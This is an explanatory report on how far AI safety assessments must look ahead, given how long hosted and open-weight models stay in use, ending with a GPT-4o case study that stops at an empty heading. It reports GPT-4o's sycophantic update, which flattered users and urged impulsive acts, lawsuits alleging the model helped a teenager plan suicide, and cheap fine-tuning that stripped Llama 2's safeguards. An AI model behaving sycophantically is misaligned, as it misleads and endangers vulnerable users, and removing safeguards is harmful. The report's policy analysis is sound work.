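# How far ahead AI safety planning must look, given how long deployed models last

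## What it means to match a planning horizon to a deployment lifetime

Developers of large AI models usually assess a model's risks before they release it. They test what it can do, how easily someone could misuse it and how well its safeguards hold up. They use the results to decide whether to release it and with what protections. This assessment describes the model and its surroundings at one moment, but the model may stay in use for years, while people connect it to new tools, train it further, or rely on it for work that the testers never considered.

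The planning horizon of a risk assessment or safety commitment is how far ahead its makers intend it to hold. The deployment lifetime of a model is the time from its release until nobody uses the model or its copies in ways that matter for safety. The horizon can sometimes safely be much shorter than the lifetime. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can reassess it next quarter and switch it off if something has gone wrong, so a forecast of a few months may be enough. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can also reassess it, but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The necessary horizon therefore depends on both how long the model lasts and how long the developer can still act.

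### Weights, hosting and copies

A language or image model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. In training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Weights are data and can be copied perfectly, and anyone who has them, along with suitable software and enough computing power, can run the model.

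A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, or on a partner's. Users never receive the weights. They send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software call the model). The provider can restrict or end this access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that work while a model is running, lists the options: slow down requests, suspend a customer, withdraw one version of the model on a published timetable, or shut down the whole platform. Providers call the announcement of a withdrawal "deprecation" and the date when requests to the model begin to fail "retirement."

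Open weights are model weights that the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, explains that outsiders can then adapt the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see what users do or revoke their access. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which protects their data but makes misuse harder to detect. Mistral AI published Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

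A fine-tune is a derivative made by training an existing model further, usually on a small amount of data. This costs very little compared with the original training. *Public Safety*, the chapter on weapons and cyberattacks in the same NTIA report, cites researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without harming its performance. People also make derivatives by merging models, compressing a model, or adding an adapter, which is a small add-on file of weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the result stays on the provider's servers and the provider can withdraw it.

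Organisations also build models into larger systems, adapting other software and staff routines to fit the model. Whether the model is hosted or open-weight, a correction is not complete until it reaches every organisation that built on the model.

### Four quantities and a rule

Four lengths of time are enough to compare these arrangements:

- Deployment lifetime (L): the time from a model's release until nobody uses it or its copies in ways that matter for safety.
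- Period of control (C): the time, counted from release, during which the developer can still change, restrict or withdraw the model.
- Review cycle (R): the interval between one scheduled reassessment of a risk, policy or law and the next.
- Correction time (T): the time from finding a fault to having it fixed, or the model withdrawn, wherever people use it.

The rule that connects them is a simplification for comparing cases, not a result from the research literature. It assumes that the developer keeps control for as long as anyone uses the model. In the worst case, a new danger appears the day after a review, goes unnoticed until the next review, R later, and takes a further T to repair. The old assessment therefore has to hold for R + T before a new one replaces it. As long as the reviews continue, this period is the same whether the model runs for two years or twenty.

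Now suppose that control ends before use does. Reviews after that point can still find faults, but the developer can no longer mend them. The last assessment made under control has to cover all the use that remains, which is L − C. Planning has to allow for the longer of the two periods:

foresight needed = the larger of (R + T) and (L − C)

Suppose a provider hosts a model, reviews it every three months and can correct a fault everywhere within one month. It keeps control until it retires the model, so L − C is zero and the assessment has to hold for four months. Now suppose another developer publishes the weights of a model that people use for ten years. C is about zero, so the assessment has to hold for ten years, and more frequent reviews would not shorten that period.

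The rule is approximate. The last assessment may already be some months old when control ends, and a strict count would add those months. Reviewers catch only what they think to look for, so a fault can survive several reviews. A developer has to plan with an estimate of L, because L can't be measured until it is over. L also doesn't continue just because a copy of the model still exists, since an old model may stop mattering once better tools are freely available. This is the idea behind marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

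### What copying, fine-tuning and integration change

Copying brings C close to zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which is a real barrier to casual misuse. Determined people can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Licences offer limited help. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

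A developer can also lose control of a hosted model if its weights are leaked or stolen, so C equals L only while the weights stay secure. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), someone reportedly leaked the largest Llama 3.1 model before Meta released it. The 2026 edition found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

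A developer can delay losing control of a model by releasing it in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a developer hosts a model for six months and then publishes weights that stay in use until year ten, the rule still requires nine and a half years of foresight, only six months less than if it had published them at the start. But the developer can make a better final assessment, since it can draw on six months of observed use.

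Fine-tuning lengthens L, because someone who has adapted a model to a minority language or a specialised trade has a reason to keep it after its developer has moved on to newer models. The adapted model still contains the original's weights, in altered form. Fine-tuning also changes the model being assessed. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reason about the distribution of possible later variants, partly because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

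T gets longer as customers build on a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days. Neither had been public long enough for many others to build on it. O'Brien et al. expected companies to hesitate more once customers depended on a model, because a shutdown can break those customers' products and in some industries could lead to deaths. If correction takes nine months instead of one, planning for the hosted model in the example above must look twelve months ahead instead of four.

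Even a complete withdrawal may leave damage that T does not include. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and in 2021, two years after it stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The system was a government risk classifier, which is very different from a general-purpose model, so the case shows only that harm can continue for years after a shutdown.

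### Predicting far ahead and staying able to act

A developer that is about to lose control of a model must predict what people will be able to do with it after years of fine-tuning, using tools that do not exist yet. A developer that keeps control does not need to predict year five, but in that year it will still need people monitoring the model, a working way to restrict it, and contracts that allow it to do so. In the invented example, the developer of a hosted model with a ten-year life would need to predict four months ahead and stay ready to act for ten years. Lawmakers can require this kind of readiness, as the EU has done for digital products by requiring a support period, during which the maker must keep fixing security faults.

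O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worked out what readiness involves. They assumed that testing before release will miss things, because testers overlook a risk or someone later finds a way to get more out of the model. Their "deployment corrections" range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down completely, and include limits on the rate of use, capabilities and permitted applications. In one of their fictional scenarios, a company raises the number of requests users may send per hour after a long period of safe use. The change lets users run the model as an autonomous agent, and one group uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it again some months later. The original assessment may have been sound for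 the model under the original limit.

Most of the advice is to prepare by agreeing fallback systems with customers, writing the right to restrict service into contracts, and deciding who may order a shutdown when the chief executive is unavailable. These steps keep T short but do almost nothing about L − C, as the researchers acknowledge. They exclude openly released models such as Llama 2, for which they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable, and their first recommendation is that developers keep control over access.

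OpenAI (2024) made a similar distinction in a comment to NTIA on open weights. It said it had offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020 partly because access to an open-source release "cannot be adjusted" if the model proves harmful. With Microsoft, it had since disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it said would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. OpenAI acknowledged that revenue was another motive for the API, but its argument about control does not depend on the motive. The comment also said that an open release would require developers to test a reasonable range of the changes a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning, as OpenAI later did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). If a future model posed severe risks, safety might have to come from outside the model, such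 as through better screening of synthetic DNA orders or early access for defenders of critical infrastructure.

NTIA's report followed in July 2024. In its chapter on public safety, NTIA wrote that releasing weights, like releasing any digital data on the internet, "cannot feasibly be reversed". It found too little evidence to justify restricting such releases then, or to rule out restrictions for good, and advised the government to monitor the risks and remain able to respond. It proposed measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one.

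The readiness NTIA had in mind applies to the next release. Once a capability has appeared in open weights, the agency wrote, it may be impossible to remove it entirely, so restrictions work best before that happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, which is little warning for a model that may stay in use for many years.

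Later writers have largely accepted that release is irreversible and asked what can still be done. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. The company rolled back a 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering, but it had no way to roll back the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pairs worst-case testing before release with tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough. Tse and colleagues add that if a developer decides after release that an open model is too dangerous, the response has to move to the wider ecosystem of hosting platforms, downstream developers and society's own defences.

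Testing practice has not caught up with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing models with the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The reviewers commended the policy for considering that automated AI research might bring unexpected improvements, but scored it only 25% for how well it explains the way later enhancements are included in the assessment. Testing with today's tools is reasonable for a hosted model that the developer will test again in three months, but it covers only the beginning of the period for weights that people may still be running in ten years.

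## How long models stay in use: evidence from scientific papers and downloads

The ten-year lifetime in those examples was hypothetical, and nobody can yet check it against experience. BERT, a text-analysis model from Google and one of the oldest language models that researchers still use, dates only from 2018. Outsiders must estimate lifetimes from mentions in scientific papers, downloads of weights, and the records of companies that handle requests to models. These sources show when a model stops being popular more reliably than when people stop using it.

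### Time to peak and lifespan in science

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, covering 2019 to 2025. She included only models that scientists could use as tools and that outsiders could obtain as weights or through an API. The citing papers came from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature.

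Many papers mention GPT-3 in the introduction but never use it, so a citation does not show that anyone ran the model. Trišović therefore gave the citing sentences, with some of the text around them, to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. She told it to answer as if it had written the paper and say whether it had mentioned the cited model as background, used it unchanged, or trained it further. Using or training a model counted as adoption only if the model helped produce the scientific result, not if it just helped with writing. This left 22,504 papers that had adopted a model.

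When tested against hand-labelled sentences, the classifier had a false positive rate of 6% and caught only 58% of the real cases of adoption. The missed cases lower the totals, but Trišović compares each model only with its own best year, so they distort her results only if the classifier misses a larger share of cases at some model ages than at others.

She defines two measures. Let u be the number of papers that adopt a model in a given year of its life.

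- Time to peak is the model's age when u is highest.
- Lifespan is the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which u stays at or above half its highest value.

Suppose 1,000 papers adopt a model in its peak year. Its lifespan ends when the yearly count drops below 500, even if 400 papers a year go on using it for another decade.

In every group of models released in the same year, use rose, peaked and fell. The peak came 4.0 years after release for models from 2019, 3.4 years for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. With each later year of release, time to peak fell by 27% and lifespan by 23%. The curves Trišović fitted to each group imply lifespans of roughly five to six years for the 2019 models and about two years for the 2023 models.

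The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. Trišović advises caution with the figures for the 2023 models, which had only three years of data. When she restricted the analysis to models with at least four years of data, the yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27% to 18%. The decline is still clear, but at the slower rate, time to peak would take about six years to fall by 70%, rather than about four.

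Trišović also found that a model's other characteristics barely help predict its lifespan once its release year is known. Release year and size together account for 92% of the variation in lifespan, and adding architecture, developer type, API access and whether the model is a fine-tune leaves that figure almost unchanged. She reports that openness matters little too, but 53 of the 55 models in her subgroup comparison are open, so her sample can hardly test this. A sample with more closed models might well show a difference because, as Trišović points out, researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely.

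### What happens below half of peak use

Half of peak use is a poor cut-off for safety planning, though a sensible one for a scientist who wants to know how long a tool will stay current. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one working copy and has no reason to care how many other people still use it. Because the cut-off depends on each model's own peak, a very popular model can also reach the end of its "lifespan" with more users than a minor one ever had. Trišović acknowledges that an absolute measure, such as the number of years with at least a certain number of adopting papers, could lead to different conclusions.

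Her method also cannot show a long tail of low use. She estimated each lifespan by fitting a parabola to the model's yearly counts. A parabola is symmetrical, so the fitted use falls as fast as it rose and soon reaches zero. If the curve has a peak of height P and a curvature of b, it stays above a fraction θ of that peak for

2 × √((1 − θ) × P / b) years.

Lowering θ from 50% to 30% therefore lengthens every model's lifespan by about 18%, and the percentage change from one release year to the next stays about the same. Trišović tried thresholds from 30% to 70% and found that lifespan shrank by 22% to 23% per release year at all of them. She takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but most of the agreement follows from the shape of the curve. She also had little data on decline, with 213 yearly observations across all the models before the average peak and 57 after it.

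Her retention scores say more about the tail, because they use the counts themselves. For 26 models released before 2022, she divided adoption in 2025 by adoption in the model's best year. These are the ten highest scores:

| Model | Released | Use in 2025 as a share of peak use |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | 79% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 2021 | 72% |
| CodeT5 Base | 2021 | 67% |
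| XLM-RoBERTa | 2019 | 66% |
| T5-3B | 2019 | 59% |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 56% |
| mT5-XXL | 2020 | 54% |
| SciBERT | 2019 | 52% |
| Transformer-XL | 2019 | 47% |

Nine of the 26 models were still above half their peak use four to six years after release. The ranking lists only the top ten, and the tenth was at 47%, so the other 16 could be anywhere from 47% down to zero.

A developer of open weights has to plan for the model's whole deployment lifetime. Scientists were still using GPT-2 at nearly four-fifths of its peak rate after six years, so a developer that relied on the two-year lifespan of the 2023 models could plan for too short a period.

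Trišović excludes the three models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025 from her lifespan estimates, because nobody knows yet when their use will peak. They may turn out to be among the longest-lived, so she describes her estimates as lower bounds. Scientists may also stop citing a model once it becomes a standard part of their laboratory's software, so old models can drop out of the record while people still use them. This affects the oldest models most.

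Most of the models in the table analyse text or code, or are small by current standards, so their marginal risk is low. The table is more useful as evidence of habits, because it shows that people keep using a working tool for years after better ones appear. If they do the same with a much more capable model, those later years of use will matter more.

### Papers that rely on withdrawn models

Hosted models have clearer end dates, because providers publish them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) matched those dates to 74,029 papers published from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. The researchers used an open model from Google to list every model run for each paper, then checked 425 entries by hand and found about 95% of them correct.

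Of the 74,029 papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By 24 June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated, and 34.3% on at least one that had been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from the three companies had been shut down, so nobody could repeat that part of the work through an official interface. The versions that were shut down had lasted between four and a half months and just over three years.

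Dong and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because authors often give only a product name, such as "ChatGPT", which the researchers could not match to any date. But some of the matches they did make may push the figures too high. Only 14% of mentions named an exact version. For a family name such as "GPT-4", the researchers used the family's retirement date, reasoning that providers usually discontinue a whole line at once. Their own list has exceptions, since in July 2026 OpenAI had set an end date for one version of GPT-4o but not for two later ones.

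The percentages show that work can depend on a hosted model even after the provider has shut it down. If researchers used the model to label a dataset, for example, any mistakes in the labels remain, and nobody can rerun the model to find out how they arose. The percentages do not measure how many people still use old models, because a paper from 2023 stays in the count even if its authors changed models the next week.

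The same survey contains some of the best evidence on the continued use of older open models. The share of papers at the three main conferences that used a BERT-generation model fell from 82% in 2023 to 59% in 2024, 44% in 2025 and 31% in the first half of 2026. But the conferences were growing, and the number of these papers rose slightly, from about 1,990 of 2,430 in 2023 to about 2,180 of 4,955 in 2025. The category includes models derived from BERT, some of which may be recent, so these counts may overstate the use of old weights. Still, most figures on commercial use are shares, and a falling share of a growing market can hide steady or even rising use.

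Poorer countries also relied more on these older models. In 2025, countries where the older models' share was ten percentage points higher tended to have a 26% lower GDP per person. Dong and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, but it fits their explanation that richer countries moved to newer open models faster. If they are right, the last users of a model may be those least able to pay for a replacement.

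### What a download count can show

People can run open-weight models without being observed, so researchers usually estimate use by counting downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. The count can therefore be far higher or far lower than actual use.

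Download counts often overstate how much old models are used. Software developers run automatic tests whenever they change their code, and a test may download a small, familiar model just to check that loading works. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a very small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

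Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. Models from before 2023 still had suspiciously high download counts, so for many of their results they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, reasoning that better or more efficient versions usually appear well within a year.

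The one-year filter is a reasonable way to find out which developers are gaining ground, which was the researchers' aim. It cannot measure how long models last, because it excludes downloads of models more than a year old. That removes downloads by automatic tests, but also those by a hospital or small business that relies on a three-year-old model. The data also cover only models that were public when the data were collected, so the past downloads of any model taken down before then are missing. The researchers have published their weekly data, and their dashboard shows results with and without the filter, so others could look for real use among the downloads of older models, though they would need some way to tell it apart from the tests.

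Lambert and Brand's own measure of adoption also stops a year after release. They list total downloads up to 23 May 2026, and models from 2023 still rank high. Among models with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), one version of Mistral 7B had 58.7 million downloads and the smallest Llama 2 had 31.2 million. But because a running total can never fall, these models could be in heavy use today or could just have been popular two years ago.

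Download counts can also greatly understate use. A company may download a model once, copy it to thousands of machines and run it for years. Lambert and Brand note that this can appear as a single download, and that cloud services may also keep their own copies. A model can therefore be heavily used in a month with no downloads. Download data record when use could have begun, but not when it ended.

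This matters most for the largest models. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, partly because they are cheap to run and convenient for testing. The open models with the most dangerous capabilities are likely to be much bigger and to be downloaded less often, though each download may lead to more use.

Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures nevertheless agree on the main trends. That seems right about which developers are ahead, but the measures can diverge when a model family is declining. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models, Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Yet developers were still basing about a tenth of new derivatives on Meta's Llama models. The zero is also misleading, because OpenRouter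 supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, so a model in eleventh place would have been counted as unused.

### Business use and API traffic

Models appear most short-lived in OpenRouter's records. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the ten leading models there in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none of them had existed ten months earlier. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked models by customer spending and found that 70% of the top ten were still in the top ten after four weeks, and 50% after eight.

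The ranking of developers was much steadier, and 87% of the top ten remained in it after eight weeks. Many customers seem to move to a newer model from a company they already use. Demirer and colleagues saw this with Anthropic, whose new Sonnet models took most of their business from earlier Sonnet models.

A model that drops out of the top ten can still keep some of its users. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, grouped OpenRouter's customers by the month in which they first used a model and tracked how many came back. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the customers who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. The researchers believe these customers had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their systems around it. This is an inference, because they could not see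 the text of the requests, and five months is a short period for judging whether customers stay. They also saw some customers of the Chinese company DeepSeek leave its models and then return, so a drop in use can be temporary.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still appears in Aubakirova and colleagues' data at about $34 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), when Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $2. The researchers suggest that customers were saving GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks, but some may have been running old software that nobody had updated.

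OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how quickly models are replaced elsewhere, since the service exists to make switching easy. Longpre and colleagues decided against using them, partly because OpenRouter's customer base is limited. Evidence from ordinary company software points to slower change. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, draws on records from more than a thousand of its customers. Companies in the sample took up new models quickly, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 17% of them in its first month, but were much slower to remove old ones. In March 2026, 22% were still using GPT-4o, which was almost two years old, and about the same share were using the much newer GPT-5.4.

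These companies might have kept GPT-4o only for minor tasks. More than 70% of organisations in the sample used at least three models, and Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models sent over 90% of their traffic to one. But GPT-4o was also the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined that month, so at least some customers relied on it heavily. The sample is also biased, since Datadog's customers use cloud services more than most companies do, and its analysts hand-picked the models they compared.

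A model can therefore fall out of OpenRouter's rankings within months while other companies still use it for everyday work two years after its release. The provider of a hosted model at least has a record of that use. OpenAI can see which accounts still send requests to GPT-4o through its API and warn them before retiring the model.

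## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model its provider still controls

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and was still running two versions of it for software developers in early December 2026. Between those dates, it undid a faulty update within days and twice removed the model from ChatGPT, its chatbot. OpenAI never published GPT-4o's weights, so it could restrict or withdraw its own service at any time. When corrections took a long time, a lack of technical control was not the reason.

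OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, making five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. Developers who used the API could instead choose a snapshot, a dated version that stays the same until OpenAI shuts it down. The main snapshots date from May, August and November 2024.

### An update undone in days

The faulty update reached ChatGPT's users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored its use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24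 hours.

Counting from Sunday, OpenAI took about two days to correct a product with 500 million weekly users. It could move this fast because it still had the previous version and nobody had had time to build anything around the new one.

Tests before the release had missed the fault. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the effect of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers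 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short planning horizons generally have this weakness. A provider can find and reverse a fault almost at once if it shows up in a weekend. But a trial of a few days cannot reveal what months of flattery do to a lonely or unwell person, and the next quarterly review may not either unless someone is looking for it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks.

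### Removed, restored and removed again

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to keep it available to paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said the company would track the model's usage when deciding when to retire it. OpenAI later said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

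OpenAI already knew that this warmth could be a problem. It acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog that month. It also said ChatGPT would soon respond differently to people making high-stakes personal decisions. Willison thought more caution was right, but pointed out that people who already relied on the model for advice could feel its sudden removal as a loss.

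OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice of the second removal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It did not give safety as a reason.

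Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% still meant about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then, so if OpenAI's percentage covers all ChatGPT users, the share was higher among those who could choose it. Some users organised as the #keep4o movement, which accused OpenAI in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of breaking public promises about how long the model would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". Other users were trying to rebuild the model at home through the API, where it was still available.

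VentureBeat had earlier reported one critic's view that the protest was evidence against GPT-4o, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but others had ordinary reasons to object, such as losing a writing routine that worked. The number of protesters doesn't measure how many people the model was harming.

Business, enterprise and education customers kept access to GPT-4o a little longer in custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 3 April 2026 as the end date for this access. ChatGPT's voice and image features, which use a similar model, did not change.

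### What the lawsuits allege

By the time of the final removal, several families had sued OpenAI over deaths and mental health crises that they blamed on GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company and Altman for wrongful death. They claimed that the model's human-like manner and sycophancy had led to his death, after months of conversations in which it allegedly helped him plan his suicide (Fortune, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users" and had released it without the safeguards they needed (Fortune, 2025).

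OpenAI called the November cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints, according to a summary of an Associated Press report in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese archive of AI incidents. More suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general and five private complaints from one week in October 2026. The state suits concern ChatGPT and its safety for children more broadly. The states filed them separately but coordinated them and share the same lawyers.

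A San Francisco court is handling many of the private suits together. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, the coordinated cases include claims about how OpenAI designed and deployed GPT-4o. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

If the plaintiffs are right, the April 2025 rollback reversed a sudden worsening but did not remove the underlying fault. Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began in September 2024, seven months before the bad update, so the version OpenAI restored would have had a milder form of the same problem.

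OpenAI has not said that it retired GPT-4o because of the lawsuits, and it removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day. Legal risk may well have played a part, but OpenAI's announcement contains no direct evidence of it. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, does present the retirement as a response to the lawsuits.

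### Where GPT-4o still runs

Removal from ChatGPT did not affect most of the API. The exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI shut down on 17 February 2026 after three months' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of API retirements, shows that developers got six months' notice that the May 2024 snapshot would end on 23 October 2026. The August and November 2024 snapshots remain available until 14 January 2027. A few related speech models will remain available longer, and the last one with GPT-4o in its name, a transcription model, is due to end on 26 February 2027. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown by buying dedicated capacity.

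Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and retires them on its own timetable. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, one type of deployment for the two older snapshots ended on 31 March 2026. In June 2026, Microsoft listed 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for all three snapshots, and it set the same date for the November snapshot in its US government cloud. If it kept to that schedule, the ordinary model left Azure before it left OpenAI's API, though Microsoft plans to keep running customers' fine-tuned versions until October 2027.

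OpenAI undid the April update to GPT-4o in about two days, but withdrawing the model is taking much longer. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged the problem with emotional dependency and first removed GPT-4o. It ended individual subscribers' access in ChatGPT six months later, and will end the main API snapshots 17 months after the first removal.

The second figure overstates how long most people were exposed, because free users permanently lost access in August 2025. OpenAI also said it was changing how ChatGPT handled sensitive conversations, which may have fixed part of the problem without a withdrawal. People who use the API for tasks such as sorting invoices face little risk from an overly affectionate model. But some developers may have built companion chatbots on the same snapshots, and their users would still be exposed.

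### How long hosted models last

Other hosted models have been retired sooner than GPT-4o, and at least one lasted longer. The table shows the number of months from the date in a version's name, which can be slightly earlier than its public release, to its retirement from the developer's own API. The retirement dates come from OpenAI's list and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the version date for GPT-4.5 comes from Microsoft.

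| Model | Version date | API retirement | Months | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 snapshot) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 snapshot) | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 26 | 3 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | Under 5 | 3 months |
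| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 61 days |

The table exaggerates how much shorter the newer models' lives seem to be. It includes a model from late 2025 only if its developer has already retired it or set a retirement date, so any that go on to last three years are missing. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, will have lasted 21 months when it shuts down in January.

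Developers also remove models from consumer apps much sooner than from APIs. OpenAI took GPT-5.1 out of ChatGPT in March 2026, less than four months after its release, but will keep it in the API until April 2027. Models may stay available even longer on a partner's cloud. Under its June schedule, Microsoft will keep GPT-5 on Azure until February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. Anthropic says that Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock and on the version of Google Cloud that Google manages.

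Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Customers can use this date to plan, but a model can stay active after it. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026 and was still active in December, so a safety team that used the published date as an estimate of deployment lifetime would have underestimated it.

These lifetimes mostly depend on whether a model is still worth running. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and lists safety risks among the disadvantages of doing so. It keeps the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again. OpenAI said it was retiring the May 2024 snapshot and other old models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. A provider may happen to retire a hosted model before anyone finds its faults, but not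 as a safety measure.

### Notice periods and the exception for safety

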